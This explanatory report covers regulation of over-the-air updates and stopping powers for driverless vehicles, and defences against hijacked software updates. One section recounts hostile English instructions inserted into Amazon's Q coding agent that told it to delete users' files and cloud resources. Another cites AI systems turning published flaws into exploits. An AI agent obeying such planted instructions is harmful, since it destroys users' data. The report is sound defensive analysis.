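Halder, Ghosal and Conti (2019), in *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles*, list several large software recalls, including one of 4.3 million General Motors cars whose airbags might not have opened, and write that over-the-air updates could have avoided them all. Under American law, the updates would have saved owners a trip to the garage, but the manufacturers would still have had to report the defects and tell the owners about them.

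NHTSA made the same point to Tesla in October 2021. While the agency was investigating crashes into stopped emergency vehicles, Tesla had sent out an update that helped its cars detect those vehicles' flashing lights, but had not filed a recall. NHTSA asked why, and wrote that a manufacturer must file one whenever an update reduces an unreasonable safety risk. So American law also forbids making such repairs without a recall, but without filings like those China requires, NHTSA may have to find them itself.

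### A recall of two million cars

That investigation led to one of the largest over-the-air recalls so far. The recall concerned Autosteer, the part of Tesla's Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane while the driver supervises.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2021 | NHTSA opens an investigation after crashes at emergency scenes |
| June 2022 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis |
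| 5 December 2023 | Tesla decides on a recall, while disagreeing with the agency's analysis |
| 12 December 2023 | Tesla reports the recall of 2,031,220 cars and starts sending the update at about the same time |
| April 2024 | NHTSA closes the investigation and opens a new one into whether the repair works |

NHTSA was concerned that Autosteer did too little to make drivers pay attention. The update made the warnings more prominent and added checks when a driver switched the system on. It also suspended the use of Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings.

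The first cars received the update within days of Tesla's decision, which is extremely fast compared with a workshop recall. Reaching that decision had taken 28 months. Over-the-air delivery shortens the final stage of a recall, but not the earlier stage in which the regulator and the manufacturer argue about whether a defect exists.

Installing the update also did not prove that it worked. Manufacturers report to NHTSA every quarter how many recalled cars they have repaired, which for an over-the-air recall means how many have the new software. This count is a good measure of whether the fix worked if the software corrects a wrong number in a brake controller, but a much weaker one if the aim is to change how drivers behave, because a driver can still look at a phone after the car is updated.

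Before closing the original investigation, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. It opened the new inquiry because cars with the update had kept crashing and its own tests had raised concerns. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the repair and could easily reverse it. In May 2024 the agency told Tesla it knew of 20 crashes involving updated cars. That was reason enough to ask for data, though it doesn't prove that the update failed, since some crashes would happen with any system.

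China had approved many of these cars in advance and had received filings on updates since 2022, but in January 2024 SAMR still announced that Tesla would recall about 1.6 million cars there to repair the same weakness. Neither country's system had caught it before sale, probably because it appeared only when large numbers of ordinary drivers used Autosteer on ordinary roads.

### What each system catches and misses

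| | Japan | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| State steps in | Before an update that could affect safety standards | Before every update, at least to receive a filing | After evidence of a defect |
| Speed of a new function | Slowest if it needs a permit | Fast if a filing is enough | Fastest |
| Regulator's workload | Steady; about seven permits a month | Many filings, with closer examination of a few | Little at first, then long investigations |
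| Likely to miss | Risky updates that the manufacturer classes as harmless; faults that tests don't reveal | Problems hidden among routine filings | Bad updates, until people report harm |

American regulators still have to do this work, but later. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Tesla cars using Full Self-Driving. It originally gave Tesla until 19 January 2026 to answer a set of questions, but in March NHTSA (2026) gave the company until 13 April to answer some of them because of the volume of data. An agency that investigates afterwards depends on the manufacturer for evidence, and the manufacturer may have changed the software again by the time the evidence arrives.

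South Korea applies two of these approaches to one product. Under its trade agreement with the United States, it accepts American-made cars that meet American standards. *Tesla Korea's 'unverified' FSD under scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that about 45,000 American-made Teslas use Full Self-Driving in Korea, although the system has never had an official Korean safety evaluation. Teslas made in Shanghai, which account for more than 70 per cent of the company's Korean sales, do not have the feature.

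In October 2026, Tesla applied to Korean regulators with a five-page document to add full self-driving to its China-made cars. The regulators rejected the request on 20 November because it lacked detailed technical evidence and safety data (Nam, 2026, *Korean authority rejects request for full self-driving for China-made Teslas*). They did not find that the system was dangerous. They could demand evidence before the first Shanghai-built car received the system, but for the American-made cars they are asking for it after tens of thousands of drivers have started using the system.

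### Is prior approval worth the delay?

Manufacturers argue that approval is too slow for software updates. According to Teslarati, former Tesla board member Hiro Mizuno wrote that companies could not keep up if they had to repeat the approval process for every update to a self-driving system. The EBC, the lobby for European businesses in Japan, makes a milder request. In *Digital transformation (DX) (including automated/autonomous driving)*, a set of recommendations, it asks the ministry to work with Europe on procedures that are "internationally harmonized, simple and rational".

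Delay can also lead to deaths. If an update fixes a braking fault, people keep driving with the fault while the update is examined. Carmakers also have a commercial interest in over-the-air updates. Halder and colleagues cite a forecast that these would save carmakers $35 billion in 2022, up from $2.7 billion in 2015.

None of the three countries requires approval for every update. If one did, Mizuno's objection would be decisive. Japan requires a permit only if an update could affect compliance with safety standards, and it reuses its audit of the company for up to three years. The fees are trivial for a carmaker. The Japanese panel's concern about large-scale changes over a network still holds.

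Prior approval is much easier to defend for new functions than for urgent repairs. A car that can't yet change lanes by itself puts nobody in danger, so a few months of testing cost the manufacturer money and cause the driver some inconvenience. With a braking fault, the waiting time matters a great deal, and the Japanese ministry left that figure out of its review.

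## Who can order a driverless vehicle to stop?

The company that runs a driverless vehicle, the police and a regulator can all order it to stop. The vehicle also stops by itself when it can't continue safely. Germany, Britain and California all divide the power to stop in roughly this way. Their rules are much less detailed about who may restart a stopped vehicle or move it out of the way, and San Francisco's two best-known failures both concerned what cars did after stopping.

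"Stopping" a driverless vehicle can mean four different things:

- **The vehicle's own manoeuvre.** A sensor fails or thick fog comes down, and the vehicle pulls over or halts in its lane. It is then in a safe state, which vehicle rules call a minimal or mitigated risk condition.
- **A remote command.** Staff in the company's control room stop one car or the whole fleet.
- **An order on the road.** A police officer or firefighter directs a car to stop, stay where it is or leave.
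- **Suspension.** A regulator withdraws permission for the service, and every car has to come off the road, including those that work perfectly.

Only the vehicle itself and the company can use the software to stop the vehicle. A police officer can stop one car by standing in front of it, but a regulator that suspends 500 cars relies on the company to park them.

### After the vehicle has stopped

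A stopped car may still be in danger, for example in the fast lane of a motorway. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) list nearly 30 reasons why a car might make such a stop, including flash ice, a lost radio connection and passengers who interfere with the controls. They point out that the car's resulting position is only the least risky one available at that moment.

Under the European Union's type-approval rules, a fully automated vehicle may leave this stopped position only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. If fog caused the stop, the car can continue when the fog lifts. If a sensor has broken, somebody has to get the car off the road, but Kröger and Brettin found nothing in the rules on how to do this. The EU leaves the procedures to the manufacturer's operating manual.

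The remote operator's job is also difficult. According to Kröger and Brettin, one person may be responsible for several vehicles, have little to do for hours, and then have to understand an unfamiliar street from incomplete data. They consider mistakes rather likely, but expect fewer as operators gain experience.

### Germany: a person who can switch the car off

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. The Act requires each vehicle to have a technical supervisor, who must be a human being and not a company. The supervisor can deactivate the vehicle at any time but does not have to watch it constantly.

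The federal ordinance *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022) requires an operator that wants to run vehicles in an area to show that they can be deactivated there at all times. The operator must also submit the supervisor's criminal record certificate and driving records, so the authorities know who can deactivate the vehicles.

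Suppose a delivery lorry blocks the lane and the car could pass only by crossing a solid white line. The car stops, proposes a way round and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor can approve the proposal or suggest another manoeuvre, but the car must reject any suggestion that would endanger people. The supervisor can stop the car without its system's approval, but can move it again only if the system accepts the manoeuvre. Swiss law is stricter. According to Kröger and Brettin, if the automated system can't leave the safe state by itself, only a driver at the scene may move the car.

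The car must also stop if it loses its radio link to the supervisor or detects an intruder on that link. This is sensible for one car, but if a mobile network fails across a city, the rule could stop every driverless car there at about the same time.

The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) can take a whole vehicle type off the road. Under the ordinance, it must revoke an approval if it cannot rule out a danger to life, and it may suspend the approval while it investigates. It can also require the manufacturer to provide access to software and algorithms. A separate authority, usually at the state (Land) level, approves the area where the vehicles operate.

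Police officers can direct driverless cars because the Act requires the cars to obey traffic rules, which include police directions. The Bundesrat, which represents the states, wanted the Act to mention these directions expressly, as it said in its opinion on the bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021).

These rules are all in force, and Germany last amended the ordinance in May 2026, but few vehicles operate under them yet. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a briefing by the German parliament's research service, reports trials in many cities but no significant numbers of driverless vehicles. It also describes a 2025 ordinance that lets a person drive a vehicle remotely, which could give operators another way to clear a stranded car.

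### Britain: one company for the software, another for the journey

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law on 20 May 2024, divides companies' responsibilities between two roles, though one firm may hold both. The *authorised self-driving entity*, typically the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The *licensed operator* is responsible for journeys on which nobody in the vehicle is in charge, and must detect and deal with problems.

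The operator has to respond if a driverless taxi breaks down on a roundabout, but the authorised entity has to correct any software fault that keeps making taxis stop there. The Act does not give the operator a right to approve or refuse the correction, so a taxi firm could be responsible for removing stranded cars without having control of the software that caused them to stop.

Once vehicles are in use, the Transport Secretary can order a company to correct a problem or make amends to those affected, and can fine it. The minister can also change, suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation. The police can direct and seize driverless vehicles.

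Local government also has a role, but only before a service begins. A company that wants to run a taxi-like service under the Act's permit scheme needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority. The power to grant consent does not let a council official stop a car that is blocking a bus lane.

Much of the Act depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and implement the full system in the second half of 2027. Britain's division of responsibility between the two companies is therefore clear in the Act but has not yet been seriously tested.

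### California: permits, notices and emergency instructions

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits to test and deploy driverless cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission issues permits to carry passengers in them. Either agency can suspend the permits it issues, and the DMV can do so immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to the public.

For years, a police officer who saw a driverless car make an illegal turn could stop it but had no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, AB 1777, a state law passed in 2024, has allowed officers to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours. The notice is not a fine, but it gives the DMV a record on which to base restrictions.

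The law also lets emergency officials send a company an electronic instruction to keep its cars out of an area, such as the streets around a large fire. Within two minutes, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. Each car must have a two-way voice link so an officer beside it can speak to a remote human operator. The DMV's new rules give companies 30 seconds to answer emergency services and allow the DMV to limit a fleet's size, speed or area instead of suspending the whole service.

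The federal regulator, NHTSA, can act through recall law but has no binding rules on remote operation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it began consulting in July 2026 on new voluntary guidance that may include chapters on emergency responders and remote assistance, and it will accept comments until at least 31 July 2027.

### Cruise: the car that moved again

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

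| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | After other incidents, the DMV asks Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet, to at most 50 cars by day and 150 by night; Cruise agrees |
| 2 October 2023 | The crash |
| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspends Cruise's permits for driverless cars with immediate effect |
| 26 October 2023 | Cruise pauses driverless operations in every city |
| November 2023 | Cruise recalls 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash |
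| December 2024 | General Motors stops funding the robotaxi business |

The car stopped by itself at first. The restart was the failure, because the car could start moving again without anyone confirming that it was safe. A human driver who had just hit somebody would probably have got out to look.

The DMV's suspension took effect quickly, but it came 22 days after the crash. According to the DMV, Cruise had shown officials video of the collision without disclosing that the car had then dragged the woman. Cruise at first disputed this. The DMV depended on Cruise for its evidence, as NHTSA did on Tesla.

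California's order applied only in California, and Cruise itself decided to stop its driverless cars in other states. The cars were already off the road by the time of the recall, so the software update was a condition for their return. Cruise also needed the DMV to restore its driverless permits, which the DMV had not done when General Motors withdrew.

### The power cut: cars that stayed where they were

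On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, a sister company of Google, was running driverless taxis across the city. Some stopped at junctions and stayed there, adding to the traffic jams.

According to Waymo, its cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But in some cases a car sent remote staff a request to confirm that it could proceed. With so many lights out at once, requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and the cars waited.

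Waymo suspended the service that evening, sent its cars a command to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in groups. Service resumed the next day. The company also announced a software update that would give the cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights with less delay.

Each car behaved cautiously, as designed, but together they blocked streets that emergency vehicles might need. Police and city officials had the authority to order the cars moved, but Waymo's staff had to answer the cars' requests for help or send someone to collect them. Nobody had planned adequately for hundreds of cars to need help in the same few hours.

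The emergency instructions that California introduced six months later would have helped only partly. The law gives the company two minutes to direct its fleet to leave an area, but a car that needs a human to approve its next move may remain in the junction if that human has a long queue of other cars. To prevent this, California would need to require enough remote staff for a citywide failure, or cars that can reach the kerb without their help.

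### What UN Regulation No. 185 requires

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted on 24 June 2026 for the first UN rules that cover driverless vehicles generally. The binding version, UN Regulation No. 185, will enter into force around the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month, but the United Nations (2026) still called Regulation No. 185 a draft in a notice dated 30 July.

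A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, contains very similar requirements for countries such as the United States and China. Each country decides whether and how to put it into national law, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

Both texts require an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), they rely less on fixed tests with a pass mark than on these three duties:

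- **Safety management.** The manufacturer needs audited procedures for managing safety from design until the vehicles go out of use.
- **Safety case.** It must set out a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough.
- **Monitoring and reporting.** It must follow how its vehicles perform on the road and report serious events to the authorities. Each vehicle must also record safety-related data.

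The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objected that an injury needing "medical attention" could trigger a report even if somebody only went to a pharmacy for a bandage. Too many trivial reports could hide the important ones, but a regulator that had received a full report of the Cruise crash on the first day could have acted much sooner.

The alliance also criticised a rule in the draft global text that is directly relevant to the Cruise case. The rule would require a car to stay still after a collision unless a road safety agent, such as a police officer, directed it to move. The alliance objected that in many parts of the United States an officer may take a long time to arrive. This is reasonable, since a car left in a dark motorway lane can cause another crash. Letting a trained remote operator authorise the move, after checking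 around and under the car, might deal with both this danger and the danger of injuring someone by moving the car.

Regulation 185 recognises a remote off switch, which it calls *remote termination*. According to a British paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, this command disables the automated driving features until somebody lifts it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) counts 19 references to remote functions in the regulation, which defines only remote termination and not remote assistance, the kind of help that ran short in San Francisco.

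UN experts are aware of these gaps. In autumn 2026, Britain asked what a vehicle must do after it reaches a safe state, and suggested possible rules for when expected remote help does not arrive (GlobalAutoRegs). In October, the European Commission proposed requiring an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, and separating the operator's duties from the manufacturer's (GlobalAutoRegs). The experts' first meeting to work on such changes begins in The Hague on 7 December 2026, and their drafts are due by January 2029.

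Even a complete Regulation 185 would leave many decisions to national authorities. It governs vehicle approval, while national or local law determines who may run a taxi service, what the police may order and when a city may close its streets to driverless cars. Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the powers of approval authorities also covered countries that receive vehicles approved elsewhere. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), Britain answered that it covered only the authority that granted the approval. A country that accepts foreign approvals will therefore need its own laws if it wants to stop a service quickly.

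### More people can stop a vehicle than can update it

The table sets the power to stop a driverless vehicle beside the powers to move it again and to change its software.

| Power | Germany | Britain | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop without an order | Vehicle | Vehicle | Vehicle |
| Stop it remotely | Technical supervisor | Licensed operator | Company's remote staff |
| Give orders on the road | Police | Police | Police; emergency officials can also clear an area |
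| Suspend the service | KBA | Transport Secretary | DMV; Public Utilities Commission for passenger services |
| Move a stopped vehicle | Technical supervisor, if the vehicle accepts the manoeuvre | Licensed operator | Company |
| Change the software | Manufacturer, with the KBA's approval | Authorised entity, within the terms of its approvals | Company, with the DMV's approval for some changes, such as a new operating area |

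In all three places, the law allows more parties to stop a vehicle than to change its software. This is reasonable because a police officer who stops a car unnecessarily usually delays its passengers by a few minutes, while an unnecessary or badly written update can put thousands of cars at risk. The officer can also see that a car is heading towards a fire hose without understanding its software, whereas only a few people are qualified to judge an update.

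The difference between the regulator's control over suspensions and its control over updates is smallest in Germany. Under the German ordinance, any change to an approved driverless vehicle needs permission from the regulator, the KBA, before use. Read literally, this covers even a small bug fix, so the KBA controls updates nearly as firmly as suspensions. Regulation 156, by contrast, lets the manufacturer decide first whether an update affects an approval.

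Technical control is also much more concentrated than legal authority. The DMV could suspend Cruise's permits, but Cruise had to call in the cars. Emergency officials in California can clear a street of driverless cars only by sending an instruction to the company. The company that sends the updates often runs the remote commands too, perhaps over the same network. If an attacker or a fault disables that network, a regulator may still have the legal power to stop the fleet but no quick way to do it.

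## How do faulty or hijacked updates spread, and what limits them?

Faulty and hijacked updates spread because the receiving systems install whatever comes through a trusted channel. Vendors and operators can limit the damage by requiring several separately held keys to release an update, sending it to a few systems first, and testing it before it reaches important equipment. These measures delay updates, and attackers can now exploit a flaw very soon after its fix is public.

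### Four failures of trusted channels

In June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya entered companies through M.E.Doc, a tax program that most Ukrainian firms used. M.E.Doc's maker, a small family business, was supposed to control the updates, but hackers from Russian military intelligence had broken into its servers. The security company ESET later found a hidden entry point in three updates released from April to June. Companies could postpone the updates, but they needed the program to file their taxes and had no reason to be suspicious.

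NotPetya then spread by itself to other computers on the same networks, including many that had never run M.E.Doc. Microsoft initially counted 12,500 infected machines in Ukraine and found infections in 64 other countries. The final number was far higher, since the Danish shipping company Maersk alone had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, which took ten days. Malware that entered through tax software in Ukraine had stopped Maersk's port terminals in several countries. Refusing an update at one site therefore gives little protection if the site shares an open network with another that accepts it.

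The American company SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that monitors computer networks. Russian intelligence officers broke into the system SolarWinds used to build Orion and added hidden code. SolarWinds then signed the result and released it as a genuine update between March and June 2020. Customers decided when to install it, and some avoided the hidden code because they were slow to update. Up to 18,000 customers installed an infected version, including about a quarter of the roughly 1,500 electric utilities that reported to NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid.

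The attackers used this access to break into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The attack came to light only in December 2020, when the US cyber security agency, CISA, ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect Orion. Agencies had to replace the software and do the harder work of finding out what the attackers had already done. CISA's acting director expected recovery to take up to 18 months.

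On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled satellite modems across Europe. Viasat, an American company, owned the network, but a subsidiary of the satellite operator Eutelsat ran the part that failed, according to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022). The attackers got in through a badly configured remote-access device and sent the modems commands that customers could not refuse, overwriting key data in the modems' memory.

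Viasat found no evidence that the attackers had used its normal process for updating modems. The Record, a cyber security news site, reports instead that the attackers reached a server that delivered software updates and used it to send destructive software. The difference matters for defence because signing every update gives little protection if an ordinary management command can also erase a modem.

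The attack took 40,000 to 45,000 modems offline, and thousands never worked again, according to The Record. Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by the end of March. Because of the attack, the German turbine maker Enercon lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 wind turbines with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts, as Euronews' *Satellite outage knocks out control of Enercon wind turbines* (2022) reported. The turbines kept running in automatic mode, according to Power Technology, so the grid did not lose their electricity.

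Enercon needed almost eight weeks to reconnect 95 per cent of the disrupted turbines, according to Modern Power Systems' *Enercon turbines disrupted by satellite cyber attack* (2022). It had to replace damaged hardware in the turbines, and many wind farms had no backup link.

The largest of the four failures was an accident. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its Falcon software, which monitors computers for attacks. The file made Windows crash and restart repeatedly. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reported that the file was available for only 78 minutes. In that time it disabled about 8.5 million devices, which Microsoft put at under 1 per cent of all Windows machines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

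CrowdStrike let customers stay one or two versions behind on Falcon itself, and many thought this protected them from faulty updates. They could not delay the separate channel that delivered rapid information about new threats, and the faulty file came through that channel. It could therefore crash computers even at a hospital that had stayed two versions behind.

Withdrawing the file did not help machines that had already crashed, because they could not start up to download a repair. Staff had to fix many of them by hand. By 29 July, ten days later, the number of machines online was back to about 99 per cent of its usual level, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

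### Hostile instructions for an AI agent

In July 2025 an outsider added a few sentences to Amazon Q, AWS's AI coding agent, telling it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The outsider proposed the change to the product's public code and could get it accepted because an access key had broader permissions than it needed.

AWS controlled the channel and released the altered version itself. Programmers could refuse it only if they had turned off automatic updates in their code editor. The product had been installed nearly a million times, but that figure does not measure how many people received the bad version. AWS withdrew the bad version about a week after release. AWS said that an error in the added code had stopped it from running and that no customer lost anything.

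Luck played a large part in this. The hostile part of the update was written in ordinary English, so a malware scanner would probably have missed it. The agent already had permission to delete files, so the outsider did not need to break into any customer's computer.

### The cost of waiting

NotPetya is also a good argument against responding to these cases by delaying every update for a month. It spread partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed in March 2017, more than three months before the attack. The attack therefore hurt companies that had not yet installed Microsoft's fix as well as those that had accepted the hijacked update.

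Publishing a fix also helps attackers find the flaw. They can compare the old software with the new, see what the vendor changed, and work out how to attack systems that still run the old version. Uptane, a standard for securing vehicle updates, lists this comparison among attackers' goals.

AI has made it much faster to turn published flaws into working attacks. In *Can AI weaponize new CVEs in under 15 minutes?* (2025), the security researchers Efi Weiss and Nahman Khayet described an AI system that produced such attacks in 10 to 15 minutes, for about a dollar each. In *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025), Ullah and colleagues tested AI agents on 841 published flaws, and the agents produced a working attack for 51 per cent of them, at an average cost of $2.77. Both results come from models much weaker than those of late 2026, so they probably understate the current danger.

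Tangade, Pambhar and colleagues (2026) write in *zk-ScalHard* that the time before attackers exploit a flaw is falling from an average of 771 days to less than an hour. They give this figure as background to their proposal for checking vehicles, so it deserves less weight than the direct tests. A successful attack is also easier to produce in a laboratory than on a real plant, where firewalls and unusual equipment get in the way.

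PHP is a programming language that an estimated 70 per cent of websites use. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before website owners installed the fixes.

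By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). An operator that always waited 30 days before installing updates would have run the vulnerable version for at least 25 days after those first successful attacks.

Some organisations found a safer way to wait. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). A water utility could do something similar by disconnecting its pump agent from outside networks and running the pumps on older automation while its engineers test a fix. The pumps would run somewhat less efficiently, but the utility would avoid most of the pressure to choose between installing an untested update and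 leaving a known flaw exposed.

How long an operator should wait before installing an update depends on the chance that the update is bad and the chance of an attack in the meantime. An urgent security fix therefore calls for a shorter wait than a new feature. CrowdStrike had a good reason to send updates quickly, since information about a new threat is of little use a month later, but it made the mistake of sending the file to everybody at once.

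### Signing an update and guarding the keys

Code signing is the basic defence against forged updates. The vendor signs the file with a private key, and the receiving system checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone alters the file on the way, the check fails. Halder and colleagues recount that Tesla added code signing after researchers took control of a Model S through its wi-fi connection.

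The weakness is the private key, because anyone who steals it can sign anything. Many vendors keep it on a server that signs updates automatically, so an intruder on that server may be able to sign updates without stealing the key. An *offline* key, kept for example on a USB stick in a safe, is much safer because an intruder on the vendor's network cannot reach it, but a person has to fetch it for every release.

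The Update Framework, an open specification that dates from 2009, combines both kinds of key by dividing the work of signing into four roles:

| Role | What it signs | Where its key usually is |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that systems should trust for the other roles | Offline |
| Targets | The sizes and hashes (digital fingerprints) of genuine files | Offline |
| Snapshot | The list of current versions, to prevent anyone from mixing files from different releases | Online or offline |
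| Timestamp | A regular statement of which snapshot is the latest | Online |

An intruder who takes over the online timestamp key still cannot approve a malicious file, because that requires a targets key, which is kept offline. If a targets key is stolen, the holders of the root keys can cancel it and name a new one. According to the specification, if enough root keys are stolen, the vendor should assume that attackers have already installed malicious software on the machines.

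The timestamp protects against a *freeze attack*, in which an attacker who controls the connection keeps sending the same old, validly signed files so that the system appears to be up to date. If the timestamp expires after a day, the system detects the problem. *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, from the open-source signing project Sigstore, calls the timestamp the most controversial part of the framework because it addresses such a narrow threat. The threat seems less narrow now that a few days without a fix can be enough for an attack.

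Expired signatures should not stop a machine that is already running. Uptane's deployment guide recommends letting a vehicle's computers start with valid software even after the signed information that came with it has expired. Critical infrastructure needs the same rule, because otherwise an attacker could stop pumps just by blocking the update server.

### How much do several keys help?

A threshold rule requires a minimum number of signatures from a larger group. Suppose a vendor gives one key each to three employees and requires any two signatures for a release. If a thief has a 5 per cent chance of stealing each key, and the thefts are independent, the rule fails when the thief gets exactly two keys or all three:

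3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.007125 + 0.000125 = 0.00725

The chance of failure is therefore about 0.7 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single key. Requiring all three signatures would lower it to 0.0125 per cent, but a lost key or an employee on holiday could then block an urgent fix. If only two are required, the vendor can still release the fix when one key is missing.

The number of keys matters less than the number of signatures required for a release. Uptane's guide suggests that a supplier have two keys and sign with at least one, so that it has a spare if the other is lost. Under the same assumptions, a thief then has a 9.75 per cent chance of success, nearly twice the chance with one key. The guide therefore recommends requiring more signatures where a supplier's software runs on many of the vehicle's computers. For the root role, it suggests requiring signatures from five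 of eight keys.

In practice the thefts may not be independent. The three employees might keep their keys in the same office, use the same model of security device, or believe the same fake email from their boss. They may also all sign whatever the release system sends them, in which case an intruder in that system wouldn't need to steal any keys.

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an event that exposes every key at once. The two-of-three rule then has about a 1.7 per cent chance of failing, more than double the earlier figure. Requiring five of eight keys would lower this only to about 1 per cent, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared event. Putting the keys in different organisations, with different equipment and staff, would help more than adding keys in the same building.

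### How Uptane protects a vehicle

Uptane, which Tangade and colleagues call the current industry standard, adapts The Update Framework to vehicles. A car can contain more than 100 small computers from many suppliers, and two cars of the same model may need different software. *ScalOTA* (Shoker, Alves and Esteves-Verissimo, 2023) explains that The Update Framework did not provide for a manufacturer that decides which updates each computer should get.

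Uptane therefore uses two separate sources. The *image repository* stores the software and certifies that it is genuine. People manage it with mostly offline keys and might change it every few weeks. The *director* selects what each car installs. It runs automatically with online keys because it must respond to cars at any hour.

Imagine that a supplier has written new software for the brakes of one model. It reaches a car as follows:

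1. The supplier signs the software, or asks the manufacturer to sign it. The manufacturer checks it, adds it to the image repository and tests it on vehicles reserved for that purpose.
2. The car's main computer sends the director a signed list of the software on each of its computers.
3. The director compares the list with its own records, works out which updates are compatible, and signs an instruction for this particular car.
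4. The main computer downloads the instruction, together with the image repository's signed description of the same software.
5. It checks that both sources give the same file name, length and hash. It also checks that neither set of information has expired or is older than what it already has.
6. It downloads the software, confirms that the hash is right, and passes the file to the brake computer.
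7. The brake computer makes its own checks, installs the software when the car is in a safe condition, and reports the result.

An attacker who wants to install malicious software has to defeat both sources:

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do to a computer that checks both |
|---|---|
| The director | Withhold updates, or choose genuine files that do not work together |
| The image repository | Offer malicious software, which the director does not tell any car to install |
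| Both | Install anything |

Uptane's designers assume that an attacker will not compromise both update sources at once, and Shoker and colleagues assume the same of their own system. This is reasonable if different teams run the two sources on different networks. If one administrator can log in to both, the second source adds little protection in practice.

Some of a car's computers are also too weak to make all of these checks, so Uptane lets them check only the director's signature. An attacker with the director's key and access to the car's internal network could install malicious software on them. Manufacturers can save money by using these weaker computers, but should not use them to control the brakes.

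The checks are practical. For a car with 100 computers, Tangade and colleagues measured a list of 98.6 kilobytes, which took 15.4 seconds to verify. They propose a method that would cut this to 2.1 seconds. The faster method matters to a manufacturer with a million cars, but it hardly matters to a vendor whose AI agents run at 200 utilities.

Recovering from a stolen key is much more expensive. Uptane's guide recommends that the manufacturer consider updating every affected vehicle by hand, perhaps at a dealer, because the manufacturer can't be sure who is at the other end of the connection. An infrastructure operator would have to send engineers to each site, as Enercon did.

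### Giving the operator a required signature

In Uptane, the manufacturer controls everything by default. The guide also describes two arrangements for organizations, such as car rental firms or the military, that want to control their own fleets.

In one arrangement, the manufacturer keeps the image repository and the fleet operator runs the director. A bus company could then choose which genuine updates its 300 buses install, and when. It could try an update on three buses first, a right that UN Regulation 156 does not give it. But the company would have to work out which versions are compatible, and an intruder in its director could send the buses combinations that don't work together.

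In the other arrangement, the manufacturer runs both sources and the operator runs a second director. The buses install an update only if all three agree. This protects better against theft, but the operator and the manufacturer must settle any disagreement before anything can change. The weakest computers can check only one director, so the operator's signature does not protect them unless the manufacturer gives up its own.

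A water utility could use the same idea for its pump agent. The vendor would sign a new version, the utility's engineers would test it, and the agent's host computer would refuse to install it unless the utility had signed it too. The system should require the utility's signature specifically. If the vendor, the integrator and the utility each held one key and any two were enough, the vendor and the integrator could approve an update without the utility.

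A thief would have to defeat the vendor's two-of-three rule and also steal the utility's key. With the earlier figures, the probability is 0.00725 × 0.05, or about 0.04 per cent, again if the thefts are independent. The greater benefit is that an attacker who has taken over the vendor's channel needs a different key for each of the 200 utilities. That benefit disappears if small utilities all pay the same company to keep their keys and sign for them.

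The rule must be enforced by the host computer and cover every route by which the agent can change. CrowdStrike's customers could control one route, but the faulty file came through another. Similarly, the utility's signature on the program code will not stop a vendor that can edit the agent's instructions from its own website.

### Sending updates in stages and taking them back

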